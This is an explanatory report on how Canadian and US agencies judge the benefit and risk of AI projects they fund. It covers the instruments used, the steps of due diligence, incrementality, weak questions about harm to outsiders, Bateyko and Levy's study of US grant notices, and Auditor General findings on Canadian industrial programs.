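# Can governments judge the public benefit and risk of AI projects before funding them?

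## What does an official decide when a government funds an AI project?

Governments pay part of the cost of many projects run by private firms, universities and non-profit organizations. The usual argument is that a project can benefit people other than its owner, for example by creating jobs, producing knowledge that other firms can use, lowering emissions or improving a hospital service. Private investors cannot profit from those benefits, so they may invest too little on their own. Governments now support AI projects on these grounds. A company might receive public money to develop software that reads medical scans, or to rent computing power for training a model.

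A government official has to judge an AI project before the firm has done the work, and the AI system often does not exist yet when the firm applies. In Canada, which has a long and public record of industrial funding, program officers assess applications, recommend decisions and follow the projects afterwards. They judge each project's risk and its public benefit, meaning the gain to people other than the funded firm.

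A lot of money now depends on these judgments. In June 2026 the Canadian government published a national AI strategy that includes 2.3 billion Canadian dollars in spending. *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (Riehl, 2026) reports that this includes $500 million for a fund to invest in growing AI companies, $700 million to subsidize computing, $500 million for a regional AI program, and $50 million, about 2 percent of the total, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), from the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), sets benefit targets of up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031 and a 3 percent rise in GDP. The strategy was less detailed on safety, as *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) noted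 on the day of its release.

### The instruments, and who bears the loss

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets spending rules for federal departments. Its *Policy on Transfer Payments* (2008) distinguishes grants from contributions by the conditions attached to them. A grant recipient must meet eligibility criteria set in advance, but does not have to account for the money and is not normally audited. A contribution comes with performance conditions in a written agreement, and the department may audit the recipient. Unlike in an ordinary purchase, the government acquires no goods or services for itself in either case.

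Many contributions to industry are repayable. ISED makes repayment the default in the Strategic Response Fund, its program for large industrial projects, which began in 2017 as the Strategic Innovation Fund. ISED's guide for applicants describes two basic forms. Under an unconditional agreement, the firm pays back the contribution without interest on a fixed schedule after a grace period, whether or not the project has worked. Under a conditional agreement, repayments depend on an auditable figure such as the firm's gross revenue, so the total may be less or more than the contribution. Officials can combine the two. They reserve non-repayable money for activities that promise significant benefits for Canadians and fit government priorities.

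A contribution costs the government money even when the firm repays it in full. For example, a firm might receive $10 million and repay it in fifteen equal yearly instalments, starting three years later. If the government borrows at 4 percent, those instalments are worth about $6.9 million on the day it pays the firm, so the firm has in effect received a $3.1 million grant along with a loan. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Accounting Standard 3.2*, since archived, classed an unconditionally repayable contribution as significantly concessionary if its grant portion exceeded 25 percent. This fairly ordinary repayment schedule would have qualified, with a grant portion of about 31 percent.

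Conditional contributions are harder to price, and the same standard treated them as contingencies. Suppose the firm receives the same $10 million and owes 1 percent of its revenue for fifteen years. Over that period, the public receives $15 million if the firm sells $100 million a year, $3 million if it sells $20 million a year, and nothing if it never makes a sale.

With equity, the government buys a share of the company. Scott (2026) reports in *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* that Ottawa mostly avoided this in the past and relied on grants, loans and money for venture capital funds. The strategy's new $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund may take stakes in AI firms "at times". Two of the people Scott quoted disliked the idea. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry group, was uneasy about officials making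 such discretionary calls, and Lucy Hargreaves of the think tank Build Canada objected that the government would become the venture capitalist when it should be drawing in private capital. To buy a stake at a fair price, an official also needs the skill to judge what the whole company is worth, as well as whether the project is worth doing.

Subsidized computing is closer to in-kind support. Small and medium-sized firms apply to Canada's AI Compute Access Fund through an online statement of interest (ISED, *Government of Canada opens applications for the AI Compute Access Fund*, 2025). Once a firm has used the computing time, the government has nothing to recover except what the firm made with it, unless the agreement provides for repayment.

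| Instrument | Project fails, firm survives | Firm goes bankrupt | Product sells well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or non-repayable contribution | Public bears its whole share of the loss | Same | Public gains only through wider benefits and taxes |
| Unconditionally repayable contribution | Firm still repays; public loses the interest | Public is a creditor and may recover part | Firm repays the nominal amount and no more |
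| Conditionally repayable contribution | Repayments shrink with revenue, though a firm with other products may still owe something | Public probably recovers little | Repayments may exceed the contribution |
| Equity | Value of the public's shares falls | Shareholders come after every creditor | Value of the public's shares rises |
| Subsidized computing | Public has paid for the machine time | Same | Public gains only through wider benefits and taxes |

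### One decision, from the pitch to the last report

Suppose a company wants $15 million toward a $50 million project to build an AI system that finds tumors in medical scans. It applies to the Strategic Innovation Fund, whose procedure ISED's *Audit of the Strategic Innovation Fund* (2021) describes. The request meets the fund's minimums of a $10 million contribution and $20 million in eligible project costs.

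The company files a statement of interest describing the project and its expected benefits to Canada. Under the current rules, it first pitches to officials in a meeting of an hour or less. An investment officer, this fund's equivalent of the program officer, assesses the statement with an industry analyst's help and presents it to a committee. The committee can reject the project, refer it to another program, put it on hold or invite a full application. In the two years to September 2019, 55 of 1,038 statements got through. That ratio overstates how selective officials were on merit. ISED's separate evaluation of the fund (2021) found that most of the nearly 1,100 applications received by March 2020 were ineligible because they asked for less than $10 million.

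If the company gets its invitation, it submits financial statements and a detailed proposal. Due diligence then begins, which means checking the applicant and the project before anyone signs an agreement. ISED staff examine the financial risk, and outside specialists examine the technical, market and trade risks, all using standard templates with set criteria. The officer also negotiates a term sheet, which sets the split of costs, the repayment terms and any conditions the company must meet before it receives money. Riskier applicants get more of these conditions.

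A second committee reviews a summary of the project, including its benefits and risks, and the minister, not the officer, approves or refuses it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Grants, Contributions and Other Transfer Payments* explains why the work is divided. Choosing a recipient involves judgment and often large sums, so letting one person both select and approve creates a risk of bias or conflict of interest. The drawback is that the people who decide know the project mostly from a summary someone else wrote.

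Once both sides have signed the contribution agreement, the company spends its own money first and then claims back a share of it, typically every quarter for three to five years, so public money moves slowly. The Logic's *Ottawa’s flagship Strategic Innovation Fund paid out just $313 million* compares that sum with the $2.06 billion that ministers had announced for 65 projects over the fund's first three fiscal years, including $14.5 million for MindBridge Analytics, an Ottawa AI firm. The delay lets officials hold back later payments if a project goes off course.

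A grace period of two or three years follows. Then, for about fifteen years, the company makes repayments and reports each year on the jobs, research spending and other benefits it promised. The cycle takes 20 to 23 years from application to last report. If our tumor-detection company applied in 2026, its file would close between 2046 and 2049, quite possibly after the officer who recommended it had retired. When ISED's auditors examined the fund, none of its own projects had yet reached the repayment phase, so officers were choosing new projects without having seen the long-run results of any earlier ones.

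### Benefit, delivery risk and public risk

ISED sorts a project's benefits into economic, innovation and public ones. It counts health, security, the environment, skills training and inclusive hiring as public benefits, jobs as economic benefits, and spillovers to other firms as innovation benefits. Public benefit in the wider sense, the gain to people outside the firm, falls under all three headings. This wider definition excludes growth in the company's own revenue from the project, which ISED counts as an economic benefit, except where that revenue reaches other people as wages, taxes or cheaper products.

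"Risk" can mean delivery risk, the chance that a project fails, runs late, costs more than planned or does not repay, or public risk, the chance that the project or its product harms people outside it. The fund's due diligence covers four risks, all of which concern delivery or the applicant's business. Financial risk is the chance that the company cannot pay its share or meet its repayments, technical risk is the chance that it cannot build what it proposes, and market risk is the chance that nobody will buy the result. ISED's auditors do not define trade risk, but the program guide's provisions on trade disputes and export subsidies suggest that it means exposure to challenges under trade agreements.

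The current guide comes closest to an exception, because experts also weigh a project's greenhouse gas impact where relevant, and emissions affect people outside the project. But the guide has no similar item for harm that a product might do once people use it.

The tumor detector shows why the two kinds of risk need separate attention. It could arrive on time, sell to every hospital in the country and repay its contribution early, and still miss tumors in patients whose scans look different from the ones it learned from. A technical reviewer might catch this if the assignment included checking accuracy across groups of patients, but the guide describes the assignment as technical feasibility, and an entirely feasible system can still be unsafe.

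Reducing delivery risk does not reduce public risk, and can increase it. If a failed product reaches nobody, the expected harm equals the chance of delivery multiplied by the harm that the finished product would do. If better selection and closer supervision raise the chance of delivery from 40 to 80 percent, the expected benefit and the expected harm both double. This is a simplification, since some harms come earlier, such as a leak of patient records during training, and a poor product sometimes ships anyway.

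### Incrementality: what the money changes

A benefit counts in favor of funding only to the extent that it would not have happened without the public money. Officials call this incrementality. If the tumor-detection company promises 100 jobs, but without the $15 million would have built a smaller version and hired 70 people, the incremental result is 30 jobs. The public would then be paying $500,000 per incremental job, compared with $150,000 per promised job.

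If 20 of those 30 people leave other Canadian firms that cannot replace them, the net gain is only 10 jobs, and the cost per job rises to $1.5 million. The Treasury Board guide covers the same concern, that helping one business expand could reduce employment among its competitors. If the company repays everything on the interest-free schedule described earlier, the real cost to the public is closer to $4.7 million, and each cost-per-job figure falls by more than two-thirds.

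But nobody ever observes the 70. ISED limits a contribution to the minimum the project needs to proceed, and it invites applicants to explain in their pitch what would happen without the money. Both steps depend on information that the applicant has far more of than the officer does, and has good reason to distort.

Surveying recipients after they are funded does not settle whether their projects needed the money. ISED's evaluators sent a survey to 56 recipients, and 60 percent of those who answered said that their project would not have occurred without the fund. Larger shares said that it influenced the timing (76 percent) and scope (71 percent) of the work. The evaluators listed attribution and self-reported data among the limits of their study. They also reported that projects drew $43.8 billion of private investment against $2.1 billion from the fund, a ratio of about 20 to 1. This ratio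 is ambiguous because the survey does not distinguish companies that would have invested anyway from those that the subsidy persuaded. In the stream meant to attract large investments, the fund paid 2 percent of project costs, and a company that covers the other 98 percent seems likely to have gone ahead anyway. But a small subsidy may decide where a multinational invests when it is choosing between two countries, and 45 percent of recipients said that the money had a great or very great influence on where they located the project.

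A better method compares funded projects with similar ones that went without. UKRI (2026), the British research funding agency, published an evaluation of its Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund that used unsuccessful applicants as the comparison group. It measured progress in technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic principles to a proven working system. In the four programs with comparative data, successful applicants typically advanced 1.5 levels more than unsuccessful ones. This method avoids relying on the winners' own account of what they would have done without the money. But it does not fully isolate the effect of funding, because some of the gap may reflect reviewers' success in picking stronger projects.

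### What an audit can establish

Two kinds of auditor check this work afterwards. Internal auditors work within the department. ISED's Audit and Evaluation Branch examined the Strategic Innovation Fund, a departmental committee recommended the report for approval, and the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, approved it. The Auditor General of Canada belongs to the legislative branch, serves a ten-year term and reports directly to the House of Commons, according to the Privy Council Office. The Auditor General's staff can use a department's internal audits as evidence, but they choose their own subjects and publish what they find.

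Auditors' main tool for examining a funding program is the performance audit, an independent check of whether officials manage the program economically and efficiently and have the means to measure its effects. According to *What to Expect*, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's guide for the departments it examines, auditors set criteria, gather evidence against them and recommend corrections. The department comments on drafts, and the final report includes its responses to the recommendations. Performance audits "do not question the merits of government policies", so an auditor can report that officers skipped a required check or never verified the promised jobs, but cannot judge whether Canada should subsidize AI companies at all.

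Neither kind of audit is well suited to checking whether a particular judgment was right. ISED's internal auditors found that officials had completed and documented the due diligence for all 55 approved applications, but all 55 assessments could still have been mistaken. The results also depend on the criteria, which performance auditors draw from the government's own administrative policies and from best practice. If no policy requires an officer to consider harm to outsiders, a file with no mention of it can pass unless the auditors are willing to argue that good practice required it.

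## What do governments ask about safety and benefit before they fund AI?

Performance auditors check whether officials did what the rules required, so it matters what the rules make officials ask. Canadian departments publish their questions in applicant guides, and US agencies publish theirs in the notice for each grant competition. Officials in both countries ask much more about whether an AI project will succeed and help the economy than about whom it might hurt. Canadian applicants face some questions about public risk, but these vary a lot, even between two regional agencies that deliver the same program.

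### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays part of what small and medium-sized companies spend on renting computing power. The federal government announced the fund in 2024 with $300 million. In November 2026 it added $700 million and decided to pay more when companies use computing owned and run in Canada (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). Health and life sciences companies can apply to a new call until January 4, 2027 (Telecompaper, *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*). The tumor-detection company in the earlier example would fit that call well.

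The first call closed in July 2025. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025) limited eligibility to for-profit companies with fewer than 500 employees, a research team in Canada, and either revenue or a Series A investment (usually a startup's first large round of venture capital). The department aimed to check basic eligibility within five business days and decide on full applications within 60 to 90 business days of the deadline (roughly three to four months).

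Officials compared the applications on market potential, technology readiness, fit with government priorities, "recipient risk", "delivery risk", and whether the economic, innovation and public benefits were "sufficient". Both risks concern the company's ability to carry out and pay for the project. The list does not include harm to people outside the project, but ISED describes the list as incomplete and does not publish weights for the factors. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a poor answer about safety would lead to rejection or have no effect.

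ISED's *Application Guide* requires companies to submit a risk assessment with mitigation strategies and to describe any human review that guards against the AI model's mistakes. But this request appears under "business capability", near the questions about competitors and the path to market. An applicant could reasonably take "risks" to mean commercial ones, such as slow customers and rising cloud prices, rather than risks to the public. Only the phrase about human review makes it fairly clear that ISED also wants to know about the model's errors.

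An applicant can answer truthfully about human review and still leave out the main danger. Suppose the tumor detector reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumor, and flags 390 scans, including 90 of those 100. A radiologist who checks every flagged scan will remove the 300 false alarms but never see the other ten tumors. To find this out, an official would have to ask which scans a person reviews and what share of tumors the system misses, and ISED does not ask for either in the guide.

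A company also doesn't have to send any test results. The mandatory documents are a list of directors, two years of financial statements, a budget with the key team members, a commercialization plan, and the contracts for computing. ISED asks about trial deployments, but only as part of the company's description of how mature its technology is. This seems like a missed opportunity, because many applicants probably have a working system that officials could test, or at least records of how it has performed. The fund pays for running finished products for customers as well as for training new models, and it accepts only companies that already have revenue or serious investors.

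The fund's firmest rule about outside danger is that a company may not use a computing provider based in a country that is under Canadian sanctions or raises national security concerns. Officials can check that from a corporate address and a government list, which is much easier than judging how a model will behave.

### How the benefit assessment sets the price of the money

Officials' view of a project's benefits influences both whether a company gets money and whether it has to pay it back. Under the 2025 rules, ISED could let a company keep the contribution if the project had strong benefits to Canada, fit the program's aims and had an "appropriate risk profile". A company whose project had weaker benefits could still receive a repayable contribution. ISED could also agree to waive some repayments when the company reached a milestone, such as making significant intellectual property registrations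 in Canada or maintaining the public benefits of a product that did not succeed commercially.

The officials' verdict on benefits could have been worth almost $1.4 million to the tumor-detection company. If the company had spent $3 million on Canadian computing and ISED had covered two-thirds, the maximum in that call, the contribution would have been $2 million. It would have been worth the full amount if the company could keep it, but only about $620,000 on the interest-free repayment schedule described earlier, where the grant portion was about 31 percent. The company itself wrote most of the evidence for that verdict. It had to make its case before ISED made an offer, because ISED does not let companies add new benefits afterward.

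ISED staff assess the applications. They may consult outside experts, look up public information about the company, run a credit check, and ask the department's AI advisory panels how to prioritize proposals. None of this is required, so a specialist may never read a given application. When there are more good proposals than money, ISED favors those with the greatest overall benefits, technical feasibility and fit with government priorities, and it tries to spread the money across regions and sectors. Rejected applicants get no detailed feedback, so a company whose safety plan was inadequate would not learn this from the decision, and neither would future applicants.

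### The Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative

Canada's regional development agencies, federal bodies that each support businesses in one part of the country, run the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative. It helps AI companies sell their products and other organizations adopt AI. The program began with $200 million (FedDev Ontario, *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative*). A $500 million top-up in October 2026 (FedDev Ontario, 2026, *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence*) brought the total to $700 million (Nichols, 2026, *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up*). In the Prairies, the expanded program supports AI adoption in five sectors (Kervin, 2026, *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies*).

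FedDev Ontario, the agency for southern Ontario, asked companies fairly detailed questions about public risk in the first round, which opened in October 2024. Its *Application guide for businesses* required a company to name its project's financial, trade, regulatory and implementation risks, "including related to responsible AI". The agency defines these as risks to a successful outcome, so here irresponsible AI counts as a kind of delivery risk. But the same question also covers risks to the broader economy, such as the AI system's effects on workers. This part concerns people outside the company, and a good answer could count against the applicant.

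A supplementary form also asked whether the company had a strategy for developing and using AI responsibly. At a minimum, the company had to describe human oversight, who was accountable, and how it would protect the data it collected against unauthorized use. It had to cover privacy, fairness, equity and safety only "where relevant". FedDev Ontario also asked companies to show how they would comply with current and expected laws in Canada and in the countries where they planned to sell.

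The tumor-detection company would therefore have to explain who checks the system's output and how the company stores patients' scans. It would have to explain how well the system works on different groups of patients only if it considered that relevant. Careless companies, which officials have the most reason to worry about, might not see that it matters.

Companies that won funding then had to attest to their commitment to responsible AI. This has some force, because FedDev Ontario warns applicants that the minister may use any legal remedy against those who make false statements. But a commitment is hard to prove false, since a company can sincerely commit to fairness and still sell a product that misses tumors. Officials would have something to check if the company attested that it had measured the system's error rate in each patient group and attached the results.

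FedDev Ontario's form was also better than the compute fund's on incrementality. Companies had to say what would happen if they did not receive the money, and whether the project would affect other businesses in Canada. Officials would look to the second answer for the displaced jobs described earlier. ISED's application guide for the compute fund has no question about what a company would do without support. FedDev Ontario's officers at least had a claim they could test against the company's finances.

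FedDev Ontario required the results that companies promised to be measurable and verifiable, and to occur during the project, which typically lasted one to two years. Companies could mention later benefits elsewhere in the form. The short period makes the figures easier to check, but it also means that officials mostly verify early effects, such as jobs at the company. Most of a diagnostic tool's effects on patients, good or bad, would come after the last report.

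### One program, two sets of questions

In Northern Ontario, another agency, FedNor, delivers the expanded version of the same program. FedNor's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) for Northern Ontario* includes much less about public risk. Applicants must show that they have a sustainable business model, can finish the project and repay the money, and have a market for the result. A single criterion, the last in the list, requires them to show that they have considered regulation, responsible and ethical use of AI, intellectual property, and data security and privacy "where appropriate", with mitigations "where necessary". FedNor does not explain on that page what would be enough.

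FedNor reviews each applicant's business case, financial projections and past results, and looks for issues that could affect the project's success. It expects the program to lead businesses and organizations to invest in new technology, and to help businesses innovate and grow. Both goals concern the organizations that receive or use the technology, not the people they use it on.

The gap matters because FedNor also funds organizations that buy AI. Municipalities and non-profit organizations can apply, and eligible projects include "predictive analytics and decision-support systems". A town could in principle use the money for software that helps staff decide which building inspections or residents' requests to handle first. The town may know little about how the software works, and the company that built it may never have filled in an application.

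FedNor will pay for responsible AI governance and cybersecurity as part of a project, and FedDev Ontario accepted similar costs. This funding could improve safety more than another question on the application form would, since a small company might not otherwise pay for outside testing, but the company has to ask for it.

FedNor also accepts AI products for commercialization only at technology readiness level 7 or higher, on the nine-step scale introduced earlier. At level 7, a company has demonstrated a working prototype in a realistic setting. Officials could have the company or an independent tester run the prototype on data it has never seen, so they would not have to predict what an unbuilt system will be like. Earlier rules in the Government of Canada's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) in the Prairie Provinces* asked for products above that level. The requirement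 lowers delivery risk because the hardest engineering is over. It would also make a safety test possible, but neither agency lists one among its eligibility conditions.

The two Ontario agencies also differ on past spending. FedNor may reimburse costs from up to 12 months before the application, while FedDev Ontario did not accept costs from before its application deadline. For the compute fund, ISED normally accepts only costs that companies incur after they sign an agreement, though it occasionally accepts costs from as early as the date of the proposal. Reimbursing past costs is least likely to produce an incremental benefit, because the company evidently managed that part of the project without the subsidy.

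| Program and date of rules | Who assesses | Main questions about benefit | Questions about harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Access Fund (2025) | ISED staff, with outside experts if they choose | Economic, innovation and public benefits to Canada | Risk assessment with mitigation, and any human review of the model's mistakes |
| Regional AI Initiative, southern Ontario (2024) | FedDev Ontario | Measurable results during the project, effect of a refusal, effects on other businesses | Effects on workers, human oversight and cybersecurity; privacy, fairness and safety where relevant |
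| Regional AI Initiative, Northern Ontario (after the 2026 top-up) | FedNor | Market demand, business growth, benefits to Northern Ontario | Responsible and ethical use of AI "where appropriate" |

ISED has been more open about how it weights its criteria in a larger program, the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, which invited proposals to build national computing infrastructure, with applications due by June 1, 2026. ISED's *Program guide* includes the assessment criteria. Fit with five core priorities for large-scale, sovereign AI computing makes up 40 percent of the assessment, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. That weight shows applicants that national control over the infrastructure matters a great deal. If ISED published a weight for risk to the public in its other programs, companies would have a similar reason to spend time on that risk.

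### What American agencies put in their grant notices

In 2023 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave public housing officials grants to reduce crime, and some of them bought security cameras. Journalists later found that officials had used cameras with facial recognition to track tenants and searched the recordings for lease violations that could justify evictions. Members of Congress demanded that HUD step in, but the housing officials had broken no rules, because the grant program had not banned facial recognition or other uses of the cameras. HUD then prohibited automated surveillance in future grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) uses the case to show why agencies have to set conditions before funding begins, since they can rarely add new rules afterward.

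Bateyko and Levy, of Cornell University, studied how often agencies set rules on AI in advance. A US agency normally announces a competitive grant in a notice of funding opportunity, or NOFO, which explains the program's purpose, who may apply, how reviewers will judge applications and any restrictions. The researchers collected notices from Grants.gov, the federal website for grant announcements. Their final set had 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024 and excluded defense and intelligence agencies.

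They searched these notices for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", taken from definitions by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The search found 633 notices. The researchers read them and removed the irrelevant ones, such as those where a term appeared only in a standard appendix, which left 407.

In 298 of the 407 notices, the agency was funding AI directly. Of these, 124 were for research, 108 were for education and training, 60 were for building or using particular AI tools, and six encouraged partnerships with industry. In the other 109, the agency suggested AI as a way to reach some other goal. HUD, for example, proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction.

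Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2 percent, had explicit conditions or review criteria for AI. Some required information from applicants. In one 2024 notice, the Department of Energy asked which methods applicants would use and who would be responsible for the AI work. The Department of Health and Human Services asked applicants to show that they knew the federal principles for safe and responsible AI. Other notices mainly excluded AI. The Library of Congress barred recipients from using generative AI to write educational materials, and in a water pollution program, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning.

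The National Institute of Justice, the research branch of the US Department of Justice, came closest to technical review. In 2018 it offered money for AI tools against human trafficking and required recipients to hand over their prototypes at the end of the award so that a third party could audit them. The audit could find a dangerous flaw before police used the tool, but only after the government had paid to develop it.

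In an unusually frank notice, the State Department said it was restricting AI projects partly because it had no expert who could evaluate them. The department was funding work to develop American expertise on Eastern Europe, and it told applicants with AI projects to look elsewhere. The program will have missed some good projects as a result, but this seems more responsible than funding proposals that nobody in the office could assess.

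Bateyko and Levy also counted 25 notices in areas where AI could affect people's rights, including law enforcement, education and healthcare. In 2016, for example, the National Institute of Justice invited projects that would use AI to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend, so that officials could intervene. The US Agency for International Development asked for AI that would find people at higher risk of HIV from patterns in social networks. Bateyko and Levy found that agencies mostly said nothing about conditions on AI in these areas too.

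### Why the US checks purchases more closely than grants

In the US, OMB's 2025 policy on high-impact AI covers systems that federal agencies use or buy, but not grants. An agency that buys such a system must assess its costs and its likely effects on civil rights, test it before use, monitor it afterwards and consult the people it affects. A federal agency buying software that influences parole decisions would probably have to take all of these steps, but the policy would require none of them if the agency gave a state money to buy the same software.

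The Biden administration's earlier policy had the same gap, and Bateyko and Levy think it may have been deliberate. OMB's 2024 memo expressly exempted grants from its mandatory risk practices, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include them. Agencies could still apply the practices to grants voluntarily, but Bateyko and Levy found little evidence that they did. Only two of the 22 agency compliance plans they reviewed mentioned grants. Yet the same administration attached risk controls to grants in its biosecurity policy, so it did not consider such conditions unworkable in general.

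There are reasons not to attach AI conditions to every grant. Grants are meant to let recipients try things that may not work. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on transportation grants testified that certifying compliance can delay applicants or keep them out. An AI tool may also play such a small part in a project that special rules would be pointless, and a notice for a lecture series about AI, which an embassy might fund, hardly needs a risk assessment. It is therefore unreasonable to expect all 407 notices to have had AI conditions. The 25 notices in sensitive areas are a fairer test, and agencies did poorly on them.

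The study also has gaps. Agencies do not have to upload the full text of their notices to Grants.gov, and the sample leaves out the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, both major research funders. The researchers counted a general condition, such as a rule on data management, only if the agency said that it applied to AI, so they may have left out some rules that would have limited a harmful project. Reviewers may also have discussed harms without written instructions to do so. The study is good evidence of what agencies publicly asked for, but much weaker evidence of what happened in review meetings.

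Some funders may be changing their practice. In January 2025, just after the period the study covers, the National Institute of Justice published a funding notice for research on AI in criminal justice that required applicants to identify the safety and rights risks of the AI they planned to use. Bateyko and Levy point out that its wording draws on the OMB memo that had exempted grants, so at least one funder adopted the memo's approach without having to.

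### Who reads the answers

Asking better questions helps only if someone can judge the answers. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy group, calls this the "AI screening problem". Applicants pitch AI to grant judges who may not be experts in it and may miss exaggerated claims. Some applicants may also leave AI out of the proposal and buy it later with the grant, so the judges have nothing to screen. The memo relies on *One Bad NOFO?* for its main claim about missing standards, so it doesn't independently confirm that study. It does add cases that show what goes wrong when conditions exist but nobody enforces them.

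Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The Department of Justice required recipients of its predictive policing grants to comply with civil rights laws. Senators later called for a pause on the grants because the department had failed to check whether recipients' use of AI complied. The condition gave the government a legal reason to cut off funding, but it didn't protect anyone while officials failed to check compliance. Agencies sometimes recover funds over procedural breaches, but they almost never withhold money when recipients break a grant program's main requirements.

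Even a measurable standard can mislead. The National Institute of Justice ran a contest to forecast which people would return to crime after release. Researchers criticized it for rewarding entrants who exploited the scoring metrics with trivial solutions that could not work in practice. The same could happen with the tumor detector in the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 scans showed a tumor. A detector that called every scan healthy would be 99 percent accurate but would miss every tumor. Canadian officials who demand test results therefore need to know which measure to ask for.

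The Federation of American Scientists wants applicants to disclose how they plan to use AI, with more detail where the risk is foreseeably high, and it suggests that OMB add AI risk assessments to its general grant rules. To find enough qualified reviewers, it proposes that agencies hire technical experts for their review boards, borrow them through exchanges, and share a group of consultants across government. It would require less detail about routine uses, which would save applicants work and give the experts more time for the few proposals that could do serious harm.

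## What did auditors find about how industrial projects were chosen and monitored?

Better questions and better reviewers would achieve little if officials ignored the answers or stopped monitoring projects after funding them. Canadian auditors have long examined whether this happens, and the Auditor General's staff have audited federal grants and contributions since at least 1977.

In the late 1990s, auditors often could not find evidence that officials had assessed a project properly before funding it. Since about 2003, auditors of the large industrial programs have mostly found that officials do assess projects and record their assessments. Auditors now complain more about what happens after the company signs its agreement.

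Most of these audits concern aerospace, manufacturing and industrial research, not AI. But some of the audited offices now fund AI projects, following much the same steps.

### Files without reasons

In December 1998, Auditor General Denis Desautels told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (1998) that he felt some "frustration". His office had reported much the same problems with grants and contributions for 21 years. His latest chapter covered programs at Canadian Heritage, which funds cultural and community projects, and at Industry Canada, which later became ISED.

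When the Standing Committee on Public Accounts (1999) took up the chapter two months later, Desautels said that due diligence required officials, at a minimum, to consider the Treasury Board's criteria for the program and base their decisions on reliable information. He did not expect exhaustive analysis of every application.

Canadian Heritage's Multiculturalism Program gave about $19 million to 1,000 projects in 1997–98. The auditors could not confirm that officials had exercised due diligence in about 30 percent of the files they examined. They also found problems in Industry Canada's Ontario Base Closure Adjustment Program, which had $11.7 million to spend over seven years to help communities cope with the closing of military bases. For many of its projects, they found no evidence of due diligence and little sign in the files that officials had considered the approved criteria.

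Norman Moyer of Canadian Heritage replied that his staff's main failure was in record-keeping. The department had reviewed the files itself and concluded that officers had checked the criteria without recording it. This is plausible for a program whose typical grant was $10,000. But neither an auditor nor the next officer to take over an empty file can tell from it whether the project was carefully assessed.

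The 1998 chapter also covered early public funding for AI. PRECARN was a consortium of companies, researchers and government that supported work on AI and robotics, and Industry Canada could give it up to $35.4 million over six years. PRECARN chose the projects, so the department's main means of control was PRECARN's annual business plan. PRECARN submitted plans with clear performance targets, as the funding agreement required, but Industry Canada did not formally approve them, which the agreement also required. The auditors saw no evidence that officials had reviewed the plans against the department's expectations, and found that the department did not independently check the results each year.

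Michael Binder, an assistant deputy minister at Industry Canada, defended the arrangement. He said the department had wanted to "get out of micro-managing the industry" and let peers judge the projects, while its own staff took part in the board's discussions. He also pointed to favorable evaluations of PRECARN. Letting specialists pick robotics projects was reasonable, since few officials in the 1990s could have judged them well. But his defense does not explain why nobody approved the plan, since approving it would have taken little time and no knowledge of robotics.

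The Canadian government still tends to lose track of money that goes through intermediaries. According to The Logic's *Ottawa didn't track a third of its $1.7 billion annual innovation funding*, federal reviewers found that about a third of the funding they studied went through incubators, networks and similar bodies, and that the government had a limited understanding of what that money achieved.

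In 1999 the Auditor General's staff examined four programs that supported research and development in industry. Flageole (1999), an assistant auditor general, summarized the results for a House committee. Officials had exercised due diligence in the Networks of Centres of Excellence, which fund research partnerships. They had also done so, "with some specific exceptions", in Technology Partnerships Canada, a fund that Industry Canada started in 1996 for companies developing new technologies. But Technology Partnerships Canada needed to monitor its projects and their results better. The other two programs fell short in selecting projects: the Industrial Research Assistance Program, which helps smaller firms develop technology, and the Research Partnerships Program, which links university researchers with companies. Flageole said the auditors could not be sure that many of the awards in these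 two programs were properly supported.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Voted Grants and Contributions Program Management* (2001) reports that officials in the Industrial Research Assistance Program had assessed projects against all the criteria in only 15 percent of the cases examined. In 84 percent, nobody had explained why the company needed public money, so there was no recorded reason to think the money would change anything. Assessments of technical feasibility were, however, reasonably complete.

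The program relied on technical advisers, who probably assessed most thoroughly what they knew best. With AI, the technical assessment may well be weaker than the financial one, because far fewer officials can judge how a model will behave than can read a balance sheet.

Flageole's colleagues had also looked for a strategy setting out what the four programs should achieve with more than $1.3 billion over three years, but found none. Without one, an officer monitoring a project can check whether the company did the work, but not whether the work served the program's purpose.

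### Promises to do better

Officials nearly always accept auditors' recommendations but may not act on them. Serge Cardin, an MP on the Standing Committee on Public Accounts, said in 1999 that department representatives always claimed to favor improvements, but that auditors had been repeating their advice for 21 years. The committee concluded in its report that gradual reform would not be enough.

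The Auditor General's staff reviewed the innovation programs again in 2001 and reported reasonable progress. The Industrial Research Assistance Program had redesigned its procedures to examine each project's merits and need for funding more closely. The Research Partnerships Program now required applicants to provide information about other sources of money. Technology Partnerships Canada had written a due diligence guideline and was following its individual projects more systematically. But the monitoring system it had promised for its whole portfolio by March 31, 2000, was still unfinished.

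The auditors had also asked Technology Partnerships Canada to justify the size of each contribution. The program answered that the information available varied by project and that it would sometimes use alternative methods. It remained free to negotiate some amounts and documented those decisions.

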